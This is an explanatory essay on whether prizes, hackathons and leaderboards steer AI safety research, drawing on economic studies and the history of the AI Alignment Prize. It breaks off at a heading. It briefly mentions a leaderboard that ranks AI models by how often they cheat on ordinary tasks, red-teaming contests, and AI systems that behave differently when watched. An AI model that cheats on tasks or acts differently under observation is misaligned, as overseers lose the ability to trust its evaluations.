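# How prizes, hackathons and leaderboards steer the direction of AI safety research

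## What are prizes, hackathons and leaderboards, and how can they steer research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Most researchers in the field live on salaries or grants, where an employer or foundation picks a person and pays for their time. With prizes, hackathons and leaderboards, a sponsor instead sets a task or test, opens it to people the sponsor may never have heard of, and gives money or public standing to those who do well.

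A prize is a reward for a result. An early one in AI safety, described in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017), offered $5,000 for new ideas on how to make the goals of smarter-than-human AI match humanity's. A hackathon is a short event, usually a weekend, in which teams build and submit a project. Apart Research reports on its *About* page that it has run more than 50 on AI safety, which it calls "sprints". A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems or entrants by score, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One table in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of rankings from the security start-up Gray Swan, orders 20 AI models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks.

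Prizes, hackathons and leaderboards overlap. Many hackathons end with prizes. Gray Swan runs red-teaming contests, which pay people for making an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness, and it reuses attacks from those contests in its own tests. It keeps its benchmark items private as a hidden test set, so competitors cannot tune their entries to them.

### Paying before and paying after

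Prizes differ in how much the sponsor decides in advance. An inducement prize is a reward announced beforehand for whoever meets a stated goal first or best. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) includes the British government's Longitude Prize of 1714, for navigation at sea, the Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won for a flight, and the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered in 2000 for solving each of seven mathematical problems.

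A prize for completing a flight is easy to judge because the aeroplane either arrives or doesn't. When a sponsor can't define the goal that clearly, they usually set a deadline and appoint a judge. The outcome then depends heavily on the judging criteria, the written rules or scoring rubric by which judges rank entries. The AI Alignment Prize was a contest of this sort. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced that judging would be subjective and that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who funded the prize, would make the final decision.

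A recognition prize, such as the Nobel Prize, rewards past achievement without specifying a goal beforehand. It can raise the standing of a whole field, but a sponsor cannot easily direct it at one problem, as a reader observed in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*. A retroactive prize also pays for useful work already done, but partly so that other people will expect payment for such work later. A reader of Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* proposed an extreme version. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. Researchers under such a scheme would have no problem statement to follow, so they could aim only at what they guess a jury will admire some years later.

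Economists call grants "push funding" because they pay for research before it is done, and prizes "pull funding" because they pay for results afterwards. Prizes appeal to sponsors because they pay only for success, as Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that specialises in prizes, points out. But this shifts the risk to the entrants, who work unpaid unless they win, and Delaney notes that some able people will be too poor or too cautious to accept that. He proposes combining prizes with some push funding.

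### Five channels of influence

The UK government's *Smart Data Challenge Prize literature review* describes the aim of challenge prizes (also called inducement prizes) as inducing investment in a goal or focusing attention on it. For AI safety, it helps to distinguish more finely, between five channels through which prizes, hackathons and leaderboards might change what researchers do, because each would leave different evidence.

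Prize money is the obvious way to steer research, since it can make a problem worth a researcher's spare time. If money is what motivates people, then a contest with a larger prize should draw more hours of work than an otherwise similar one, students and independent researchers should respond most strongly, and the work should decline when the money stops.

Prestige may attract people as cash does, for much less money. After the AI Alignment Prize's first round, one newcomer commented under Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018) that the contest had prompted some real effort on alignment, but not because of the money. The newcomer guessed that the prize showed serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. This is only one person's account, but two other sources fit it. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where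 the contest took place, lists lack of prestige among the bottlenecks the organisers met. Rethink Priorities' review of prizes was unconvinced by very large cash rewards and advised sponsors to work on a prize's prestige and visibility instead. If prestige matters, adding a respected judge without raising the cash should attract more entries, and winners should still cite the award when they apply for jobs.

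Competitions can also steer research through their problem statements. Many people have time and skill but don't know which safety problem to work on, and a competition can direct them to one. The announcement *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* offered $50,000 for the best contribution to a single research programme, the "learning-theoretic" agenda, and winners might also get a research job on that agenda. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon*, set for 11 to 13 December 2026, has three tracks on the theme of telling rogue AI agents apart from agents that humans are steering. If problem statements steer research, projects should cluster on the organiser's tracks, and the same people should change topic when the organiser does. In principle, an organiser could separate this effect from that of the prize by publishing the same list of problems without a prize and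 seeing how much of the effect remains.

Competitions also bring in new people. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page includes competitions in a programme meant partly to lower barriers to entry. If competitions have this effect, participants with no earlier work in the field should still be working in it a year or two later at a higher rate than similar people who never took part, which attendance at the event does not show.

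A leaderboard adds a shared score, so models can be compared immediately. Without one, each developer can describe its model as safe in terms that no rival uses, and nobody can compare the descriptions. On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on cheating by AI agents under a headline that put OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models ahead of the rest. If the score steers research, developers near the bottom should work on the fault it measures and improve on it faster than on comparable faults that nobody ranks. They should also improve on tests they have not seen, since improving only on the published test would mean they had learned that test.

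### What the score leaves out

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for improving it. Economists have a model in which this happens without cheating, simply because people have limited time.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to increase effort, while critics expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the standard economic theory of the time, a worker had one task, and pay determined how hard the worker tried. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks that compete for the same limited attention, so pay also determines how the worker divides it.

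Their starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or care over detail, and a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner even if it is punctual. For a flat fee, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner likes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, any hour spent on care could instead earn more of the bonus, so the builder spends no time on care and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

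Researchers usually also care about things nobody pays them for. In a variant of the model where the worker also gains from the unmeasured task, attention shifts gradually towards the measured one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has ten hours to spend on a contest entry, a program that detects deceptive answers from an AI model. Judges score the detection rate on a test, but not the work of checking that the detector succeeds for the right reasons. Let *s* be the hours spent on the score and *u* the hours spent on checking, so that *s* + *u* = 10. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so let the quality achieved be the square root of the hours. The researcher picks the split that maximises *w*√*s* + √*u*, where *w* is how much the researcher values the scored quality relative to the unscored one. The solution is *s*/*u* = *w*², so a prize, which raises *w*, shifts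 hours from checking to the score.

Finally, suppose the entry's value to everyone else is √*s* × √*u*, because a detector is useful only if it detects something and has been checked.

| Weight on the scored quality (*w*) | Hours on the score | Hours on checking | Score (√*s*) | Value to others (√*s* × √*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
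| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 3 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the value rises at first and then falls. So a prize does good if the researcher had been neglecting the scored quality (the move from ½ to 1) and harm if the two qualities were already in balance. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

Measured and unmeasured work do not always compete. In the teacher example, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus is proportional to *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂), where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured teaching, and the ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the tasks compete, the ratio is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. If effort on one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should grow. For example, an entrant who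 builds good testing software to raise a score may find that it also makes honest checking easier.

This theory describes employees paid by a formula. A contest entrant's chance of winning is uncertain and depends on rivals, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of the shift under prizes than to its size. It still gives funders a reason to prefer grants, the closest thing in research funding to a flat fee, when an essential quality is hard to score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

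### Work that would have happened anyway

To judge whether a competition steered anyone, we need to know what its entrants would have done otherwise. Counterfactual work is work that would not have been done, or would have been done later, without the competition. Sponsors pay for this work, but the figures they usually publish do not measure it. For example, Apart Research counts more than 8,700 sprint participants and 1,700 submitted projects, but these totals do not show how many of the projects would have existed anyway.

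The number of entries to the AI Alignment Prize doesn't show how much work the prize caused. One entrant thanked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for the push to write a post "I have been putting off for a while", so the prize brought that work forward by an unknown amount of time. Another asked, under the announcement of the first winners, whether the next round would accept a paper that was already online as a preprint and due to appear in a book. The contest cannot have caused that paper, but it would count as an entry like any other.

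Counts can also understate a prize's effect, because someone may read the problem statement, work on it for a year and never enter. Even when a prize leads to work that would not otherwise have happened, Delaney warns that it can pull people away from more important work, a loss that contest records don't show. Measuring the net effect requires a comparison group, such as similar topics without a prize, or at least asking entrants what else they had planned to do.

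Few people have made such comparisons in any field. Nesta, the British innovation foundation, notes that evaluations of inducement prizes rarely deal with "additionality", the policy term for the same idea. Rethink Priorities also found little quantitative evidence, and partly blamed a reliance on historical case studies, which often mislead. A case study of a famous prize can describe how somebody won it, but not what would have happened if nobody had offered the money.

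### Why AI safety may be easy to steer, and what pulls the other way

Competitions may well have more influence in AI safety than in an older science. The field has few agreed problems, so researchers give up little by adopting a sponsor's. Mowshowitz and Slepnev, for example, invited technical, philosophical and strategic work alike. The field also has many newcomers, and beginners without supervisors are probably easy to steer. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*, a fundraising appeal, describes weekend hackathons as a filter for talent and reports more qualified applicants than the organisation can support. Senior people who might suggest other directions seem to be scarce, at least at these events. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* records its organiser's belief that the hub was the only one with expert mentors available all weekend. A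 fundraising appeal and one organiser's impression are thin evidence, and neither shows directly that competitions steer research.

Prizes are less likely to redirect established researchers. When someone whose job was already alignment asked Mowshowitz and Slepnev whether to enter, they said yes, but $5,000 split among several winners is unlikely to change what a person on a full salary does all year. Delaney expects cash to motivate academics and independent researchers more than staff at the leading AI companies, whose employers set much of the agenda anyway. Even for beginners, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists alternatives that pay a stipend or cover costs, several of them designed for career-changers, and a stipend is more certain than a prize. Rankings may influence the companies where cash can't, since a bad public score can drive away a developer's customers.

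Prizes are also an awkward fit for AI safety. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Crusan, drawing on experience at NASA, said that prizes work best when the sponsor can state a specific problem. AI safety has few agreed problems, which leaves researchers open to suggestion but also makes it hard for sponsors to specify a good problem. Delaney doubts that anyone can yet describe a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and thinks hardware for verifying what AI data centres are doing is a much better candidate. Sponsors who reason this way will direct effort towards problems with checkable answers, which may not be the problems that most need it.

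## Do prizes redirect research in other fields?

Economists have measured the effects of prizes on farm machinery, industrial patents and academic topics, mostly by comparing a prize's target with something similar that had no prize. A prize can increase work on a topic by moving people from other topics, or by bringing in people and hours that research would not otherwise have had. If a prize only moves people, an economist who wants more invention in total counts it as a failure, but a sponsor who wants to steer a field may be satisfied as long as the work people take up is worth more than the work they leave.

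### Medals for farm machinery

The best evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for machinery such as ploughs, reapers and steam engines at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) draws on the society's records, which cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. A year before each show, the society published a list of the machines it wanted improved and the prizes for each. Its engineers then tested the entries, for example by running reapers on a working farm at harvest time. They could also withhold a prize, as they did in 1877 when no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough to win the gold medal. A year later they gave the medal to an improved model by the American Cyrus McCormick.

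Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into 12 categories and tested whether each category attracted more entrants and more patents in years when the schedule offered more for it than in other years. They adjusted for each category's long-run trend and for anything that affected all categories in a given year.

The society might have offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving. Brunt and colleagues addressed this problem by using the society's fixed prize schedule. In 1855 the society adopted a three-year rotation, with tillage and drainage in one year, growing and harvesting in the next, and the preparation of crops and cattle feed in the third. It followed this rotation until 1872, and waves of invention are unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle. Because many patents are worthless, Brunt and colleagues also counted only those whose owners later paid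 £50 to keep them in force.

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | +7% | less than +1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +16% | +23% |

The figures for gold medals are the least certain because the society tended to offer medals and cash prizes for the same machines. When Brunt and colleagues control for the cash prizes, the 53% figure falls to about 22% and could be due to chance.

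Inventors also seem to have cared more about the number of cash prizes than their size. Doubling the number brought 23% more entrants, but raising the average value didn't bring any more. The typical cash award was about a third of the price of one winning machine, so it can't have paid for much development. But a winner could advertise the society's approval to farmers across the country. Prestige, and the sales it brought, probably motivated inventors more than the prize money did.

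An announced prize had no detectable effect on the odds that an inventor would switch from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those changed category. A gold medal was also associated with 36% more renewed patents among agricultural inventors who never entered. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the schedule which machines farmers needed. If so, a list of problems from a respected body can steer people who have no interest in the prize.

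Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their working paper that redirection cannot explain the boost to invention, but in the version published a year later (2012) they say that it explains part of the boost. Challenge Works reports in its 2026 literature review that historical prizes raised activity on their targets without reducing innovation elsewhere, which fits the working paper better than the published version.

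There are other reasons for caution. The prizes had no detectable effect on patents over the full century, and the positive results come from 17 years and 159 observations. An inventor about to show a machine to 100,000 visitors had good reason to patent it first, so some of the extra patents may protect inventions that would have existed anyway. Inventors who knew the rotation could also hold an invention back until its category came up. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The society complained in its journal in 1868 that improvements might wait two years for an announcement, and it later blamed the rotation in part for stagnation in some categories.

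The Royal Society of Arts, an older body founded in London in 1754, had less success with inducement prizes. Khan (2017) reports in *Prestige and Profit* that it came to regard its efforts as "futile" because of its hostility to patents. It ended up lobbying for a stronger patent system. The agricultural society let its entrants keep their patents, and a medal made a patented machine easier to sell. Because the market already rewarded good machines, it is hard to say how well the agricultural society's prizes would have done alone.

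### Awards for work already done

The 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London drew six million visitors and awarded prizes to some of the exhibits. US patenting in the prize-winning technologies then rose by 40% compared with the other exhibits. The difference remains after adjusting for each technology's earlier trend and for the quality of the patents. A comparison with technologies that *Scientific American* described on its front page suggests that publicity may have been an important part of the effect. However, the judges picked technologies they thought promising, and patenting in those technologies might have risen without the prizes. Patents are also a narrow measure, since inventors patented only about a fifth of the mechanical technologies on show.

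Recognition prizes in science have left a much larger record. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown at the same pace for ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers.

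Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches. They also had 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of their discipline's most-cited scientists. The effect is measured as log *Y* − log *M*, where *Y* is the size of a prizewinning topic and *M* is the average size of its matches. For papers, the gap after ten years was 0.335, and exp(0.335) is about 1.40.

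This effect is large, and it looks like steering. About 46% of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so slightly more than half had previously worked on something else. Jin and colleagues also checked whether research grants could explain the growth. In a subsample of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, funding stayed flat after the prize while the topics grew.

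But the experts on a prize committee may foresee a boom that ten years of past growth do not reveal. Jin and colleagues therefore report a statistical association and do not claim that prizes cause the growth. Results also varied a lot around the average, and 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. When a scientist leaves a matched topic for a prizewinning one, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss for the first topic and a gain for the second. Researchers who work close to a prizewinner's subject also tend to receive fewer citations after the award.

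Cash again mattered little. Prizes with money were associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations, while prizes for work one standard deviation more recent were associated with 14.6% more. A committee that wants to enlarge a topic should probably reward recent work and worry less about the amount of prize money.

### What teams wanted from a $10 million car prize

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) compared how the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize worked in practice with what economic theory and policy documents had assumed. The contest offered $10 million for a highly efficient vehicle. The teams cared more about the attention and standing that the competition could bring them than about the prize money, which economic theory treats as the main incentive.

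Sponsors also have more to do than theory assumes, which is to name a goal, wait, and pay. The organisers of the car prize had to turn "highly efficient" into specifications that a vehicle could meet or miss, and then run the contest while teams were still working out what was possible. Murray and colleagues found that earlier writers had underestimated both jobs and largely overlooked the work of governing a contest. According to Challenge Works, rigid rules leave no room for unexpected discoveries, but organisers who keep changing the rules lose the trust of entrants, who may leave.

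*Innovation prizes in practice and theory*, which uses the same contest as its case study, argues that neither economists nor the policy writers behind a 2010 US law promoting prizes had given a satisfying justification for them. One contest without a comparison group can't provide the evidence needed to justify prizes, but it does show organisers which problems to expect.

The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency, offered a prize for autonomous vehicles. Over the next ten years, its participants published with 31% more distinct co-authors per year than similar researchers who had not taken part, and more often with people from other disciplines. A contest can therefore change whom researchers work with long after the prize is awarded, although having more co-authors doesn't necessarily make their research better.

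Prize sponsors like to point out how much entrants spend. The 26 teams competing for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million between them. Challenge Works counts this as leverage. It also summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright in which such spending can be wasteful, because rival teams duplicate each other's work, keep their intermediate findings secret, and can together spend more than the solution is worth. The $100 million benefits the sponsor, but whether it benefits society depends on what the 25 losing teams learned and whether anyone else could use it.

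### When a race lowers quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. The incentive is much the same as in a contest that pays the first team to finish, although no sponsor announces a prize. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this incentive affects the quality of the work.

In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a result before publishing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of work would raise the credit for a result by 5%, while being beaten to publication would halve it. With no rivals, the scientist should wait. If a rival has a 15% chance of publishing within the month, waiting earns on average 1.05 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5), or about 97% of the credit available today, so the scientist should publish now. Waiting is better only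 if that chance is a little under 10% or lower. Important problems attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

Protein research is a good place to test this because the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, scores every structure on how well it was made. One score measures how much detail the experimental data contain. Another measures how well the scientist's model matches data that weren't used to fit it. The repository calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific promise by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only information available to researchers at the start.

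Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 60% more likely to be in a race with another team than teams working on proteins at the 10th percentile. They also finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of working on promising proteins doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures are lower quality. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity made little difference. For a better test, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists have the job of depositing a wide variety of structures for others to use. These scientists have less reason to race because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality falls less steeply with promise in these groups than elsewhere, whereas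 it should fall equally steeply if difficulty were the explanation. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project when Hill and Stein described it as more competitive.

The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. The repository records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the structure, but not the months spent growing the protein crystal beforehand. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, about three-quarters of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer distinguishable from chance.

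Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. At around $120,000 for a typical structure, this work has cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The repairs were possible partly because the repository's scores showed which structures were poor. In a field without such scores, flaws in hasty work could go unnoticed for years.

Scientists race to publish first even though second place is worth something. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A prize that gave the runner-up nothing would presumably increase the pressure to race. But a contest with a fixed deadline doesn't reward finishing early, so the result applies mainly to prizes for the first solution and to ordinary competition over publication. Challenge Works similarly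 says that paying the first team to reach a target favours speed, while paying the best entry at a deadline favours quality and novelty but makes judging harder. In software contests, adding competitors lowers each entrant's effort but improves the best result when the problem is very uncertain.

### The prizes people remember

The case for prizes often rests on famous examples, and a prize usually becomes famous because somebody won it. Suppose sponsors offer 100 prizes and pay out 20. If historians write about 18 of the 20 successes and four of the 80 failures, a reader will conclude that more than 80% of prizes succeed, when the true figure is 20%.

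AI Impacts' dataset of inducement prizes shows how this can happen. Its researchers spent 10 to 12 hours looking for prizes with a well-specified goal. Their summary table covers 18 prizes, plus a series of aviation prizes from the *Daily Mail*. In 2022 it listed seven of the 18 as awarded and the other 11 as ongoing. Every prize that had ended therefore had a winner, which is unlikely to be true of prizes in general. AI Impacts describes the dataset as incomplete.

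Failures are easy to find. In 2011, Brunt and colleagues mentioned two newer X Prizes, $10 million for rapid genome sequencing and $30 million for a private moon landing, as signs of a revival. The X Prize Foundation cancelled the sequencing prize in 2013, when sequencing was getting cheaper without its help, and the moon prize expired in 2018 with no winner. The sequencing prize in particular shows the problem with arguing from success stories. If a team had won, the prize would probably now be listed as a success, although the technology was advancing anyway.

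Even a prize listed as awarded may have been paid only after a long delay. AI Impacts lists the Longitude Prize as awarded to John Harrison and gives its dates as 1714 to 1735. According to Brunt and colleagues, Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, argues that the best-known prize stories are often inaccurate, and that broader samples show more of the drawbacks of prizes.

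A complete archive avoids the problem because it includes the prizes nobody won. The agricultural society announced 16 gold medals in the schedules that survive and awarded 13. It paid out about three-quarters as much cash as it had offered. Those are good results, but the society mostly asked for improvements to machines that already existed, and engineers could test them in a field.

Few modern prizes have records like that. In July 2026, Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes and so has an interest in the answer, still found only a limited number of studies with a convincing estimate of what would have happened without the prize. Those studies pointed to positive effects, mostly on intermediate outcomes.

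### How much of this applies to AI safety

In 2022 a Rethink Priorities researcher spent about 16 hours investigating whether somebody should offer tens of millions of dollars or more for solving open problems in AI alignment. The researcher noted that successful inducement prizes have often had a clear "victory state", a point at which everyone can see that somebody has won. AI Impacts included only prizes with well-specified goals, so readers can't use its list of winners to judge how prizes do without a clear victory state.

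Some safety problems do have checkable answers. A funder had suggested prizes for reverse-engineering every part of an image-recognition network of a given size, and for making image classifiers almost impossible to fool without lowering their average performance. But the agricultural results are a poor guide to problems such as whether a future AI system will deceive its developers. There is no equivalent of the harvest trial for deception, because an AI system, unlike a reaper, may behave differently when an engineer is watching. If a prize instead depends on five alignment researchers believing a proposal will work, entrants can't tell what they need to produce and outsiders can't tell whether the money bought a solution.

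Recognition prizes avoid this difficulty because nobody has to define success beforehand. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that such prizes might help a safety topic grow, particularly if they rewarded recent work. But most of the prizes in that study were respected in established disciplines, and a prize in AI safety would carry less prestige. The agricultural society's medals, too, were valuable only because farmers trusted the society.

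The finding about racing probably applies more directly, because it depends only on researchers wanting to be first. Safety researchers who compete to publish also risk being beaten if they spend another month checking their work. A cash prize for the first solution would add to the pressure to publish quickly.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much extra research an alignment prize would produce. The Rethink Priorities researcher tried to make one from the Clay Institute's Millennium Prizes in mathematics. The researcher guessed that mathematicians had spent a million hours on one of the seven problems, and so credited the prizes with seven million hours in total. An alignment prize that was a fortieth as attractive would then produce 175,000 hours of research, at about $570 an hour if it paid out $100 million. The researcher called the figures very rough, and added after feedback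 that much of the Millennium Prizes' appeal comes from their status among mathematicians. A more basic problem is that the calculation attributes every hour spent on the problems to the prizes, though mathematicians were working on them before the prizes existed. If the prizes caused only a tenth of those hours, and the same held for alignment, each additional hour of research would cost about $5,700.

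## Did prizes for alignment research produce work that would not have happened otherwise?

The AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded, ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. The first drew more than 40 entries, far more than Mowshowitz and colleagues had hoped for, and they gave six winners $15,000 in total instead of the planned $5,000. The second drew 37, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again paid more than they had promised. Only 12 people entered the third round. In their post on its results, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that two and a half months had been too short. They kept the fourth round open for five and a half months and got ten entries. In *Announcement*, they awarded four last prizes and ended the contest.

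| Round | Entries | Promised minimum | Paid | Awards | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 | about $375 |
| Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 |
| Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 |

LessWrong's entry on the prize gives the total as $50,000, but the four sums it lists add up to $60,000, as do the sums in the organisers' announcements.

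The last column shows what an average entrant earned. It rose fivefold while entries fell by three-quarters, the opposite of what a sponsor would expect if money were the main attraction. Part of the rise came from fewer people sharing a similar sum, and entrants couldn't know the final figures in advance. But anyone considering the fourth round could see that the third had paid $10,000 to 12 entrants and that the organisers were promising at least as much again. That suggested about $830 for an average entry, twice the figure for the second round, yet the number of entries still fell.

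Even the higher figures were poor pay. One reader who never entered estimated that a competitive entry would take about a month of work.

The counts are also not fully comparable. The figures for the first two rounds are numbers of entries, but the figure for the third is a number of participants. In the fourth round the organisers allowed only one entry per person, whereas some people had previously sent in lists. These differences may explain some of the apparent fall, but probably not most of it.

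### Why people stopped entering

Slepnev thought the first two rounds had benefited from novelty. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, since the novelty would have had to last five months and then vanish within weeks.

A backlog of unpublished work would produce a similar pattern and fits the timing better. Scott Garrabrant's winning post in the first round had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written. When somebody asked about entering the second round, Garrabrant listed four finished posts and asked the judges to pick whichever they liked. If many entrants had old drafts or recent posts to hand, two rounds could have used up most of them. Ten or 12 entries would then be closer to the rate at which people normally produced new work. One commenter considered the last two rounds a reasonable steady state for a prize with so little money and prestige.

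Newcomers may also have felt outclassed. One participant suggested that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. The participant had felt this way in the second round, when first prize went to a 67-page paper by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University and Tom Everitt, who worked at both the university and DeepMind. Winners with no affiliation received $5,000 of the $30,000 awarded in the first two rounds. Across all four rounds, three people (Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner) won or shared eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000.

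Yet the list of winners could also encourage people. The newcomer who credited the first round with prompting some real effort had ignored the original announcement, but changed their mind after seeing that one of the winners was someone they had once argued with on the forum and considered an equal.

The organisers could have tested the discouragement theory by checking how many losing entrants entered again. Outsiders can't do this because the organisers declined to promise a list of all entries. They thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

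Low prestige is a weaker explanation. Slepnev believed that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that the contest had little prestige to offer instead. A commenter pointed out that this could explain why few people entered but not why the number fell. Slepnev replied that fewer entries lower a contest's prestige, which then reduces entries to the next round. The commenter expected the opposite, because a smaller field gives each entrant a better chance of winning. The third round drew 12 entries and the fourth drew 10, but the fourth was more than twice as long, so entries per month fell from about five to fewer than two.

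The commenter also thought that nobody had tried offering enough money. Slepnev's guess was that ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. (The later ELK prize, for ideas on getting AI systems to report what they know, paid $274,000 and drew 197 entries.)

Finally, nobody could count on another round, because the organisers announced each one only when the previous one had ended. Someone with an idea that needed six months of work couldn't be sure there would still be a prize to enter. This explains the lack of slow, ambitious entries well, but not why people stopped sending in quick ones. One commenter argued that promising researchers might need more than a year of steady prizes before they put in the effort to compete. On that view, Slepnev and Mowshowitz stopped around the time the prize might have begun to work. Slepnev's stated reason for stopping was that a project without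 growth is not much fun to run.

### What the winners said about their own work

Two winners credited the prize with work they might not otherwise have published. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a classification of the ways optimising a proxy can go wrong, would probably have stayed unfinished. Finishing it also got Garrabrant to start writing in public, which led to later posts. Another researcher then worked with Garrabrant to turn the ideas into a formal paper and entered it in the second round.

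Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that ALTER later supported with its own prize. She said she would probably not have written the essay without the contest, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything that lacked non-trivial theorems, but this prize seemed to suit a less formal piece. In hindsight, she thought the essay had been worth writing regardless of the prize.

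In both cases the researcher already had the ideas, and the prize prompted them to write them up, which is valuable because others can then build on the work. There is less evidence that prizes started new research. One commenter promised to rush a piece for the second round, saying this was the prize "working as intended", but then found the background reading useless and missed the deadline. Another considered doing extra work to win some of the money but never did it.

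Many of the winners would have done the work anyway. A LessWrong reader said that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to focus on it. Turner replied that there was one exception, since during the third round Turner was doing coursework and research on designing molecules, and spent five to ten hours a week on "whitelisting", a way of limiting an AI's side effects. But the prize doesn't seem to have caused that work either. Turner had developed the idea for an application to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, and then extended it as a final project for a statistics course.

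The clearest example of a prize for work already under way was Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper. A reader asked why the organisers had rewarded it if they wanted to stimulate research that would not otherwise have happened. Christiano answered that he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that paying only for work that the prize had caused would leave more money with him and less with researchers. He added that it would also press every winner to claim that the prize had made a difference, which would make such claims hard to believe. Slepnev asked the reader to suggest a rule that would exclude such papers. The reader declined, saying that entrants would learn to game any explicit rule.

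Christiano's argument is a good reason not to judge entries on whether the prize caused them, but someone still needs to find out afterwards. If *Goodhart Taxonomy* and Kosoy's essay were the only work the prize caused, each cost $30,000 plus the organisers' time. If the prize also caused six other pieces as good, the $30,000 falls to $7,500. After the discussion, Slepnev thought money would do more good bringing beginners into the field than rewarding the best work.

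### A contest open to beginners

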